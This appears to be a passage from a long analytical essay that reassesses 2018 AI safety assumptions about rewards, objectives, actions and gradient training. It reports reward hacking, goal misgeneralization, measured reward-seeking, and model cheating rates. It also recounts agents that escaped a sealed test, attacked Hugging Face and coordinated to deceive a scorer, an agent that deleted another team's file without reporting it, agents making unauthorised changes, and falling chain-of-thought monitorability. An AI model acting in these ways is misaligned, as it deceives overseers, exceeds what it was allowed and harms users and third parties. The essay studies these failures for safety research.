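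Reliance on MDPs is lower, at about 4 out of 10, because most tests of language models never mention them, but it is much higher in theoretical work such as research on side effects. The strict assumption, that an agent's state includes everything relevant to what happens next, scores only 2 out of 10 for how well it holds for agents that work with real people and software. Krakovna and Leike were right that researchers can often work around this, since a language model's text contains much of the necessary memory. They were too optimistic about safety rules that limit an average or put one goal strictly before another, because a richer state does not let a single reward express those rules.

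## Objectives fixed in advance

Markov rewards cannot express every goal, and even when a reward expresses a goal exactly, training on it may produce a system that pursues something else. The intended objective is what the developers want, such as a robot that cleans the office without breaking anything. The specified objective is what they give the training procedure, perhaps a point for every room with no visible dirt at six o'clock. The learned objective is what the trained robot's behaviour aims at, which could be keeping dirt out of its camera's sight.

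Reward hacking occurs when a system earns reward in ways its developers did not want, because the specified objective differs from the intended one. In goal misgeneralization, the training reward is sound, but the system competently pursues a different goal in new situations.

Krakovna took the 2018 list's "discrete tasks or objectives" to mean training from scratch for one task. That fits the game-playing agents of 2018 but hardly any leading model of 2026, since one language model can write code, translate letters and plan holidays, depending on what the user requests. Leike took the phrase to mean having any objective at all, which still holds for practically every model because training needs something to measure. But "having an objective" is ambiguous, because developers can specify an objective without the system learning to pursue it.

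### Writing a better objective

Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by what had gone wrong with the objective. Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective. Other accidents happen because the right objective is impractical to check often. Amodei and colleagues also allowed for accidents under a correct objective, but they blamed these on poor training data or a model too simple for the job, and assumed that a system with perfect beliefs would behave correctly. This leaves out a system that understands its situation well but pursues the wrong thing despite a correct objective.

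Their discussion of side effects shows how hard it is to repair an objective. Developers can subtract points for a broken vase, but they cannot list everything a robot might break. They could instead penalise any difference between the office's present state and its state at the start, but the robot would then try to stop the staff from moving their own chairs. A better penalty compares the results of the robot's plan with what would have happened if it had done nothing, so that only its own changes count. But doing nothing is not always safe, for example when the robot is holding a heavy box.

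Another idea was to penalise the robot's influence, measured by how precisely its actions control the future. By that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million houses counts for only one bit, because the robot can either press it or not.

In *Discussion on the machine learning approach to AI safety*, Krakovna contrasted such problem-specific fixes with methods that learn the objective from human feedback. She and Leike thought the best reasons for relying on feedback alone were that a system might learn some safety concepts without extra work by developers, and that feedback might cover problems nobody had foreseen. But developers cannot easily tell when a system has had enough feedback of the right kind, and a system can game a learned reward if developers stop updating it. Both approaches are meant to specify the objective better, but neither guarantees that the system will adopt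 it.

### A correct reward and a wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Nothing else earns points, so the reward is exactly right for an agent meant to collect coins. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random reachable places, the agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward could not distinguish between them.

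Counting coins can make this failure look like partial success. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin on the right collected it in 59.13 per cent of levels. A simple program that cycled randomly through three rightward moves got 55.50 per cent. The agent's small advantage may come only from being better at avoiding lava and monsters.

Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in only 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. This is an easy remedy for developers who know which two things to separate. It did not work as easily in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go there. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the agent still relied on location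 until the region was quite large.

In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Offered a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The reward had never distinguished colour from shape, so whether this was a mistake depends on what the designers intended.

These experiments all used RL. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gave a definition that also applies outside RL. The system must still be capable of the intended task in the new situation, perhaps after a little tuning, while its behaviour fits some other goal. This excludes systems that break down, but it doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally.

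One of their agents had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is an ordinary breakdown. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully. It repeatedly lost points and scored lower than it would have by doing nothing, even though it could observe its past rewards.

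Two more of their examples show what happens when other assumptions on the 2018 list fail:

- Continual learning: an agent earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. It never stopped learning, and nobody reset its world. As it became better at chopping, it usually cut down every tree, and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not return once all were gone, it still drove them extinct. Learning after deployment corrected the goal only where the damage was reversible.
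- No RL: the researchers showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of a dialogue in which the computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then does the sum. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" It had apparently picked up the rule that it should always ask something first. There was no reward in this experiment, and the model's weights did not change.

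These examples show that goal misgeneralization can happen, but they are too artificial to show how common it is. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, made a more general argument. They gave the name "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" to the belief that training produces a model that satisfies its specified objective, and split the model's shortfall from the best possible score into three errors:

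shortfall = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error

The cleaning robot has optimisation error because training stops before finding the best settings, estimation error because the robot learns from a sample of rooms, and approximation error because its network cannot represent the ideal behaviour exactly. None of these errors can be negative, so the assumption holds only if all three are zero, which never happens in practice.

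Maier and colleagues then argue that developers must limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI, or risk losing control of it. The equation alone does not support this, because a shortfall above zero might mean only one badly mopped floor in ten thousand, and it need not amount to a coherent wrong goal. CoinRun is more worrying because its agent did have something close to such a goal.

### Does a system pursue its reward?

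A system could also learn to pursue the reward itself. In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that there was no good reason to expect this by default. The argument depends on what reward does in training. In a simple policy gradient method, a common kind of RL, the parameters θ change after each action according to

θ ← θ + α G ∇ log π(a | s)

where π is the policy, G is the return that followed the action, and α sets the size of the step. A high return makes the action more likely in similar states. Reward therefore strengthens whatever computation produced the action. If a robot turns right because it sees an exit there, training strengthens "turn right when the exit is on the right". For that, the robot needs to represent walls and exits, but it does not need to represent the place in a computer's memory that stores its reward.

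Turner added that an agent influences which experiences it learns from. Suppose training has given an agent a taste for raspberries, and a maze contains a blueberry that gives a hundred times as much reward. If the agent understands that eating the blueberry would train it to seek blueberries, it may stay out of the maze to protect its current goal, and training would then never reward it for eating blueberries. Turner also pointed out that evolution selected people for reproductive fitness, yet people do not generally aim for it.

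The argument applies to algorithms in which reward affects the system only by updating it. A planner that picks the action with the highest predicted reward has reward as its goal by design. Many systems fall in between because they plan with a learned estimate of future reward, which can differ from the reward itself.

Critics replied that selection does favour reward-seeking. Once a system understands the world well, "do whatever will be rewarded" gets more reward than "do the task" whenever the two call for different actions, which will happen often because no reward is perfect. Training should then gradually favour the policy that gets more reward. Turner answered that this argument gives a reason for the outcome without showing how training would cause it. Training can produce new kinds of computation, but it does so through small, local changes that depend on the weights the system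 already has.

That answer is weaker for language models than for an agent that starts from random weights. A language model is trained on text about graders, reward models and tests before its RL begins, so RL can strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there.

Critics also doubted the blueberry story, arguing that an agent that can predict how an update will change it can surely predict the reward too, and that an efficient planner would get the blueberry. Turner compared the agent to people who avoid a vice because they foresee what it will do to them. The comparison shows that such avoidance is possible, but people have many motives besides immediate pleasure, and an AI system might not.

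### Measuring reward-seeking

Researchers at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research have since tested the question directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as letting behaviour depend on beliefs about what the grader rewards. For example, when asked for a random odd number, one late training checkpoint noticed a stray block of data suggesting that a grader rewarded even numbers, and it answered 4.

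The researchers measured the tendency by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented articles and textbooks. The first copy's texts said that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary for-loops. The second copy's texts said the reverse. If the first copy then used comprehensions in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent (invented figures), the "grader gap" would be 50 points. The comparison with another authority matters because a model told only that graders like comprehensions might use them because it assumes users like them too.

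Højmark and colleagues applied this to several checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on. When they set other authorities against each other, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, the gaps stayed small. As a check, they tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

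The tendency also affected honesty. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on which behaviour it believed the grader rewarded, much more than the early checkpoint's did.

Turner seems right that reward does not automatically become a system's goal, since the tendency to seek reward varied so much within one training run. But the critics were right to expect that more training could push a capable system towards seeking it. The test cannot show whether a model seeks reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. A single run without safety training is also weak evidence about finished products.

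### How often agents cheat

Tests of finished products show that some of them cheat often. The security company Gray Swan launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 models, the tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* and Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) report more of the results.

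| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Opus 5, so developers can evidently reduce the problem. But even low rates add up. If an agent had 50 chances to cheat each working day, a figure invented for illustration, a rate of 0.8 per cent would mean cheating about twice a working week. Gray Swan thinks developers should aim for a rate very close to zero, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

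The large differences between models deserve more weight than the exact figures. Faisal gives a range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Opus 5.5, which overlaps with the plausible ranges for several rivals. On CheatBench, a similar test from the Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 scored 11 per cent and Grok 78 per cent, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Claude was far more honest than Grok in both tests, but the rates depend on which temptations the testers chose.

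"Cheating" also covers more than gaming a score. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it. Amodei and colleagues would probably have called this a side effect. The rates do not show whether a model cheats because its training rewarded cheating or because it generalised badly from honest tasks.

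Real incidents make the tests harder to dismiss. Faisal describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped from their sealed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Faisal also cites August research from Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later became misaligned in more serious ways.

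In September Anthropic said that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. A low reward-hacking score may also come from a model that seeks reward, because such a model would behave honestly whenever it believed the grader was checking for honesty.

### Objectives written in words

Leading developers now use prose as well as numbers to specify what they want from their models. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave and whose instructions take priority when instructions conflict. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the values and character the company hopes the model will have, and explains why.

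*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, makes a philosophical case for going further in this direction. The paper argues that preferences do not capture the full content of human values, and that AI systems should instead follow standards that the people affected negotiate to suit each system's social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. An assistant's objective would then no longer be to satisfy each user's preferences as fully as possible.

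Written rules solve part of the old problem. They can express "safety first, then speed", which no single Markov reward can. They can also give reasons, which may help a model in cases the writers did not foresee. But training cannot optimise a sentence directly, so someone has to turn it into example answers, or into scores from a grader that compares answers with the text. Those examples and scores are then the specified objective, and they can differ from the document just as a reward function can differ from what its designer wants.

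The honesty experiment suggests what can happen when a developer's written rules and its graders conflict. According to the invented documents given to one copy of the model, OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty but graders rewarded finishing the task at all costs. The late checkpoint's behaviour largely followed what the graders were said to reward. That checkpoint had no safety training, so the result does not show that a constitution fails, but it does suggest that developers should check their graders against their written rules at least as carefully as they write the rules.

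### What became of reward specification

In *Conceptual issues in AI safety*, Gauthier suggested that specifying rewards would matter only if at least four assumptions all held, including stationarity and the MDP framework. Read strictly, neither of those two holds for most widely used agents, yet reward hacking is now common enough that companies publish rankings of models by how much they do it. Gauthier's condition was therefore wrong. The four assumptions also omit the one that reward specification most obviously needs, that systems optimise objectives at all.

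Gauthier was right that the work of specifying objectives would change. In 2018 it often meant designing one reward function for one agent. Now it includes writing rules, training graders to apply them, and finding training environments that reward bad behaviour. Anthropic said in September that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove such environments, which amounts to correcting the specified objective one environment at a time. If developers abandoned rewards altogether, they would escape reward hacking in the narrow sense, but Gopher's question about the number 6 suggests they would still have to worry about what the system had learned to do.

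Leike takes the assumption to mean that a system has some specified objective. On that reading, safety research's reliance on the assumption rates 9 out of 10, and the likelihood that it holds rates 10 out of 10. Krakovna takes it to mean that developers train a system from scratch for one task. Reliance on that version has fallen to about 2 out of 10, and the likelihood that it holds for general AI is no more than 1 out of 10.

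The assumption that a system will pursue the objective its developers specified deserves more attention. The field's reliance on it is perhaps 6 out of 10, because many researchers now study its failure directly, but much work on better rewards and rules still depends on it. As a rough guide to how well it will hold, there is perhaps a one in four chance that, at the end of 2028, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will all cheat in fewer than 1 per cent of runs on a new test like Gray Swan's.

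## A fixed list of separate actions

Gauthier listed as separate assumptions that actions are discrete and that their effects are specified in advance. In research they often occur together, because someone who lists an agent's possible moves usually also writes the code that determines what each move does. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), for example, the test worlds are grids of at most ten squares by ten, and the agent moves left, right, up or down at each step. If a wall is in the way, the agent stays where it is.

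One of these worlds tests for side effects. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and loses a point for every step, and a box stands in its way. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways, so the agent could later push it back. A performance score hidden from the agent subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner. In *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*, Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) reported that two of the best RL agents of the time took irreversible actions. They found this unsurprising, since nobody had designed those agents for the problem.

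### A penalty that needs the list

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a remedy, attainable utility preservation, that doesn't require designers to say what counts as a side effect. They give the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalise any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the agent could expect on goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued goal i as well as possible. The no-op is an action that does nothing. The 2017 gridworlds had no such action, so Turner and colleagues added it as a fifth option. The agent's new reward is the old one minus a multiple of the penalty, and a larger multiple makes the agent more cautious.

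The box puzzle shows how this works. In the grid below, R is the robot, B is the box, G is the goal and # is a wall.

```
# # # # # #
# . R # # #
# . B . . #
# # . . . #
# # # . G #
# # # # # #
```

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, having the box on its starting square and having the robot on its starting square. Each gives one point, once, when reached, with a discount factor of 0.99. A goal that needs k more moves after the current action is then worth 0.99ᵏ, and an impossible goal is worth 0.

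| Move | Box goal: after the move / after a no-op | Robot goal: after the move / after a no-op | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down at the start, pushing the box into the corner | 0 / 1 | 0.990 / 1 | 1.01 |
| Left at the start, to go round the box | 1 / 1 | 0.990 / 1 | 0.01 |
| Right two moves later, pushing the box sideways | 0.951 / 1 | 0.990 / 0.980 | 0.06 |

If G counts as an ordinary square, the penalties add up to 1.05 over the five moves of the short route and 0.16 over the seven moves of the long one. An agent that gives the penalty enough weight will take the long route. The example includes a goal about the box, which makes this result easy to get. Turner and colleagues instead drew their auxiliary goals at random and found that as few as five were enough.

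The totals depend heavily on the discount factor. At 0.9 they are 1.41 and 1.30, because the penalty now falls mainly on moving around. Turner and colleagues saw the same effect in their experiments, where low discount factors led to a large penalty for every movement.

The method also misses some delayed effects. In another of their worlds, the agent is shut down unless it disables an off-switch within two steps. Suppose its only auxiliary goal is to stay on, which earns one point per step. Disabling the switch immediately should incur a large penalty, since an agent that did nothing would be shut down. But after a single no-op, the agent could still disable the switch on the next step, so the formula gives a difference of only 1 point. With the discount factor Turner and colleagues used, 0.996, the full difference would be 250 points. A planner that compares several steps of action with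 several steps of inaction can correct this if it has a good model of what will happen.

### Continuous actions and undefined inaction

The agent learns each Q by nudging its estimate towards

Rᵢ(s, a) + γ maxₐ′ Qᵢ(s′, a′)

where Rᵢ is the reward for goal i, s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over every available action. With five actions, the agent compares five numbers. If the actions vary smoothly, there is no list to go through.

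Dividing continuous actions into discrete levels, the remedy Krakovna expected, works well for a single quantity. But an arm with seven joints and 20 levels for each has 20⁷, or 1.28 billion, possible actions. Engineers can instead train a second network to propose a good action, which gives an approximate maximum. This is often accurate enough for control, but the penalty is calculated as the difference between two such estimates. In the box puzzle, the acceptable push changed the total by only 0.06, so errors of a few hundredths could hide the difference between that push and an ordinary step.

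Defining "doing nothing" is a harder problem, because better approximation doesn't help if nobody knows what to approximate. For a walking robot, it could mean cutting power to the motors, holding the present pose or continuing the present stride. If the designer chooses cutting power, the robot would fall over by doing nothing, so the actions that keep it upright look like large changes that deserve a penalty.

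Even a well-defined baseline can create a bad incentive. Turner and colleagues describe a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. If the penalty compares the present with a world in which the robot never acted, the robot may rescue the vase, collect the reward and then throw the vase away to restore the expected outcome. They avoid this by comparing action with inaction at every step.

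For software agents, asking a person is often a better baseline than inaction. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Kosoy's 2021 proposal to compare an agent with one that always hands the decision to a human. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language-model agents and uses a similar fallback, but its method still needs a finite list of candidate actions and a designated baseline.

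### Tokens as actions

The 2018 raters did not strongly expect actions to stay discrete, but the assumption now holds for the most widely used AI systems, which are language models. Text already comes in separate tokens, so nobody had to divide a continuous action into levels.

This is of limited help because a single token rarely does anything on its own. A command that deletes a folder can fit in 20 tokens, each of them harmless, and the model can still write something else until it submits the command. A penalty on side effects therefore has to apply to the whole command. Nobody can list all the possible commands, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of 20 tokens, far more than any computer could check.

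Robots have moved in the other direction. In 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence tested its model π0.5 on cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The model first chooses a subtask in words, such as picking up a plate. It then refines random numbers into about a second of continuous joint movements. In early training, the developers represented movements as discrete tokens, so Krakovna's prediction was partly right, but the finished model's movements are continuous. A monitor could read the subtask but could not tell from it whether the robot was about to grip the plate too hard.

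### Tools with unlisted effects

Krakovna and Leike read the assumption about pre-specified effects to mean that the set of actions is fixed. Whether this holds for a language model depends on what counts as an action. Its vocabulary stays fixed, but an agent that writes a program and saves it for later has added to what it can do in one step.

Gauthier's original wording, about effects, raises a different problem. An agent with a fixed list of tools can still cause changes that nobody planned. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often this happens in office work by giving 11 language models the same email, calendar and ticket tools and 201 ordinary tasks. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised, and a program counted any other change as collateral damage. For example, a user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent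 replies but also comments on a linked internal ticket.

The agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of the 2,211 runs. Even among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8 per cent included such a change. Rates ranged from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Unauthorised changes were most common when requests were ambiguous. For example, when two emails fitted the description of the one to forward, the agent was instructed to ask which one the user meant. On ambiguous tasks, the agents changed something without asking 38.8 per cent of the time, compared with 8.4 per cent on the other tasks.

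The rate also depended on whether the target had links to other records, such as a recurring series of meetings or a ticket in another tool. It was 21 to 22 per cent with such links and 9 to 11 per cent without them. The tools were the same in both cases, so a list of tools is a poor guide to risk without a description of what the tools act on.

These figures measure overstepping rather than harm, and they depend on what the researchers counted as overstepping. The models are also older than the best ones of December 2026. But the test was easier than real use in an important way, because it had only three simulated tools and the researchers could list every authorised change in advance. An employer could hardly do that for an agent with access to a whole computer.

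Labels on tools offer a partial substitute. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, lets a provider mark a tool as read-only or destructive. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points out that these labels are only advisory under the standard. A label also describes a tool in general, and almost every label could apply to a tool that runs any code the agent writes.

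Some agents now work without special tools. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra redraw a photograph in a browser version of Microsoft Paint by moving the mouse. The possible actions are again few and discrete: move, click, drag, type. Their effects depend entirely on what is on the screen, and a click that draws a dot in Paint could approve a payment on a bank's website. Actions can also affect systems that the agent's developers never meant to involve.

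### Reasoning in text and in internal states

Discrete tokens also make a model's reasoning readable. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* puts the number of layers at around 100 in leading models. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model writes out an intermediate result and uses it in the next steps. This written reasoning is called its chain of thought.

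Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, had a model reason without writing out its steps. Normally a model's last layer produces a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which the model uses to choose a token. It then turns that token into another list of numbers as its next input. Their method, Coconut, feeds the hidden state straight back in. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits, whereas a thousand 16-bit numbers have room for 16,000. A hidden state can also keep several possible next steps open. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that choosing a token commits the model to one path, which makes exact calculation easier but an early mistake more harmful.

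Hao and colleagues first trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on written reasoning, then replaced the written steps with hidden states a few at a time. The table compares results on GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, and ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require searching through many connections.

| Training | GSM8k | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
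| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's gradual schedule, with blank "pause" tokens in place of hidden states | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Answers without reasoning | 16.5% | 76.7% |

Most of the gain on ProsQA must have come from the gradual training, because blank tokens did almost as well as continuous reasoning. The maths results are better evidence that the hidden states themselves helped, though written reasoning still scored higher. The model also needed written reasoning to learn the method. When the researchers trained it with hidden states from the start, it scored 14.4 per cent in maths, no better than without reasoning.

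Later work suggests that the method does not yet work for long reasoning. In *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*, Yerram, He and Choi (2026) tested two ways of training small models to reason in continuous states. Both were competitive with written reasoning when the training examples were short, at about 25 or 62 tokens. With realistic examples averaging about 350 tokens, their accuracy fell to roughly 35 per cent that of written reasoning.

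A looped model is a compromise that does more work internally but still writes text. It runs some of its layers several times before choosing each token. If a model has four layers and runs the middle two three times, each token gets eight layers of processing. Raschka treats reports that GPT-6 Astra works this way as rumour. According to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of the model's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so any looping would be modest. Astral Codex Ten also gives two reasons developers don't loop until the problem is solved. Each loop uses computing power that could go to more written reasoning, and models learn to reason in words partly from human text, which contains no examples of reasoning in hidden states.

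Written reasoning matters for oversight because people and monitoring software can search it for signs of bad intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which Krakovna co-authored, calls this a unique opportunity.

Discrete text does not guarantee this benefit. GPT-6 Astra still writes out its reasoning, but OpenAI's own evaluations found it substantially harder to monitor than earlier models, The Stack reported in *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Looping may not be the cause. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) found no evidence that looped models are systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth, although extra loops made some tasks worse. The researchers could test only small open models. OpenAI says keeping the chain of thought monitorable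 is a core goal of its research, so whether future models can be monitored depends partly on what developers choose to build.

### Discreteness and fixed effects scored separately

Safety research's reliance on discrete actions rates about 6 out of 10. Side-effect penalties are now a small part of the field, but methods that read, filter or score text are a large part, and they all depend on there being text. The likelihood that the assumption holds is 9 out of 10 for language models, much higher than the raters expected in 2018, and about 2 out of 10 for robots. Reasoning requires a separate forecast because a model could think in continuous states and still act through tokens. There is perhaps an 80 per cent chance that the leading public models at the end of 2028 will do most of their long reasoning in written tokens. A continuous method that matched written reasoning on realistic problems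 in a large model would be a good reason to lower that figure.

Reliance on the assumption of fixed effects is lower, at about 4 out of 10. It is highest in gridworlds, permission systems and tests whose designers must decide beforehand which changes count as damage. The likelihood that the assumption holds is about 7 out of 10 for an agent that can only read messages and draft replies, and no more than 1 out of 10 for one that can run code or operate a computer. For the agents now in wide use, the assumption about effects is the one that fails, whereas the 2018 raters singled out discreteness as the concern.

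## Gradient-based learning and parametric models

Krakovna and Leike argued in *Discussion on the machine learning approach to AI safety* that a significant part of safety work is about designing objectives and so does not depend on gradient-based learning or parametric models. Since then, alternatives to gradients have become practical for language models, and far more safety research is about the internals of neural networks.

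### A gradient step and an evolution step

Suppose one parameter, θ, sets how far the cleaning robot steers to the right, with negative values for left. Its reward is R(θ) = −(θ − 3)², so the best value is 3, and θ is currently 1. A gradient step calculates the slope of the reward and moves θ uphill. An evolution strategy (ES) makes N copies of the robot, adds a random change σεᵢ to each copy's θ, and estimates the slope from their rewards. In this example, N is 2, the copies have ε = 1 and ε = −1, and σ and the step size α are both 0.1.

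| | Gradient step | Evolution-strategies step |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | θ ← θ + α × dR/dθ | θ ← θ + α × (1/Nσ) × Σ R(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ |
| Calculation | −2 × (1 − 3) = 4 | Copies at 1.1 and 0.9 score −3.61 and −4.41, so (−3.61 + 4.41) / (2 × 0.1) = 4 |
| New θ | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Needs | A smooth formula to differentiate | Only the scores |

The two methods agree exactly because the example is so simple. With random changes and many parameters, the evolution step gives only a rough estimate.

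The copies don't have to perform well. If σ is 5, they sit at 6 and −4 and score −9 and −49, both worse than the original robot's −4, but the estimate is still (−9 + 49) / (2 × 5) = 4. Moving θ by a distance s changes the reward by 4s − s², and the s² part is the same for both copies, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026), Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues found the same effect in language models with seven billion parameters. For most of training, nearly every changed copy did worse than its parent, yet the parent kept improving. With so many parameters, random changes are all nearly the same size and do similar damage, so the remaining differences in score show which directions are better. When the changes were smaller, some copies beat the parent, but training made much less progress. Averaging all 30 copies also worked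 better than following only the best one. This differs from the neuroevolution Gauthier had in mind, which keeps the best copies.

However, averaging removes little of the noise. In a simplified model by Dailey and colleagues, the useful part of each update has size α and the sideways part has size α√((d − 1)/N), where d is the number of parameters and N is the number of copies. With seven billion parameters and 30 copies, the sideways part is about 15,000 times as large as the useful part.

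### Evolution strategies on language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies (ES), with 30 copies per step, to train seven language models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Accuracy rose by an average of 36.4 percentage points with ES and 21.4 with GRPO, a common RL method that samples a group of answers to each question and uses gradients to make the better ones more likely.

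Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on two of the same models and got a different result.

| Countdown accuracy | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Qiu and colleagues | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Abdi and colleagues | 56.4% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Qiu and colleagues | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Abdi and colleagues | 37.6% | 15.2% |

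On the Llama model, the two groups report nearly the same results for ES but very different results for GRPO. The large advantage for ES that Qiu and colleagues found is therefore probably due in good part to a weak GRPO baseline, even though they tuned GRPO separately for each model. On three other sets of maths problems, Abdi and colleagues found that ES usually scored slightly below GRPO but stayed within about four points of it, which is still impressive for a method that never calculates a gradient.

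ES also damaged skills the model already had. As the Qwen model trained on Countdown, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, kept falling even after its Countdown score had levelled off. HellaSwag accuracy ended about 10 per cent below its best with ES, while it stayed stable with GRPO. ES had moved the weights roughly a thousand times as far as GRPO had, which fits the large sideways component in the calculation above. Refusing harmful requests is also an existing skill, and Abdi and colleagues did not test it, so a developer who switched to ES would have to check whether the model still refused.

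A different experiment, by Qiu and colleagues, favours ES. They rewarded a model for giving answers close in length to the shortest correct one. With little or no penalty for departing from the original model, the model trained with GRPO sometimes produced nonsense symbols of about the right length. The model trained with ES never did, even though it had no such penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that ES rewards a whole group of models with similar weights, so a trick that works only at one exact setting of the weights earns little. Whether the model gamed the same objective depended on the training method, which bears directly on the 2018 claim. However, the experiment covered one task and one model, with four runs for each setting.

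Evolution strategies (ES) can also train on objectives that ordinary gradients can't handle. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used ES to make a model's answers to factual questions agree with its answers about whether it knew the facts. Standard training treats the two questions as separate examples, so it provides no gradient for the agreement between them.

Pretraining without gradients is also possible, at least on a small scale. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) reduced the computing resources needed for each random change by building it from two thin matrices. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, the thinnest version needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. They trained a small language model that calculates only with whole numbers, using up to 1,048,576 copies per step. Its prediction error was 3.40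 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained with gradients. The two models had different designs and the transformer used a basic form of gradient descent, so the result does not show that gradient-free pretraining is better.

### Improving a system without changing its weights

A system can also improve while its weights stay as they are, if something rewrites its prompts, programs or stored memory. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, evolved prompts as follows:

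1. The method picks a prompt from a pool and tries it on a small batch of tasks.
2. A language model reads the attempts, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages, and rewrites the prompt.
3. If the new prompt does better on the same batch, it joins the pool.
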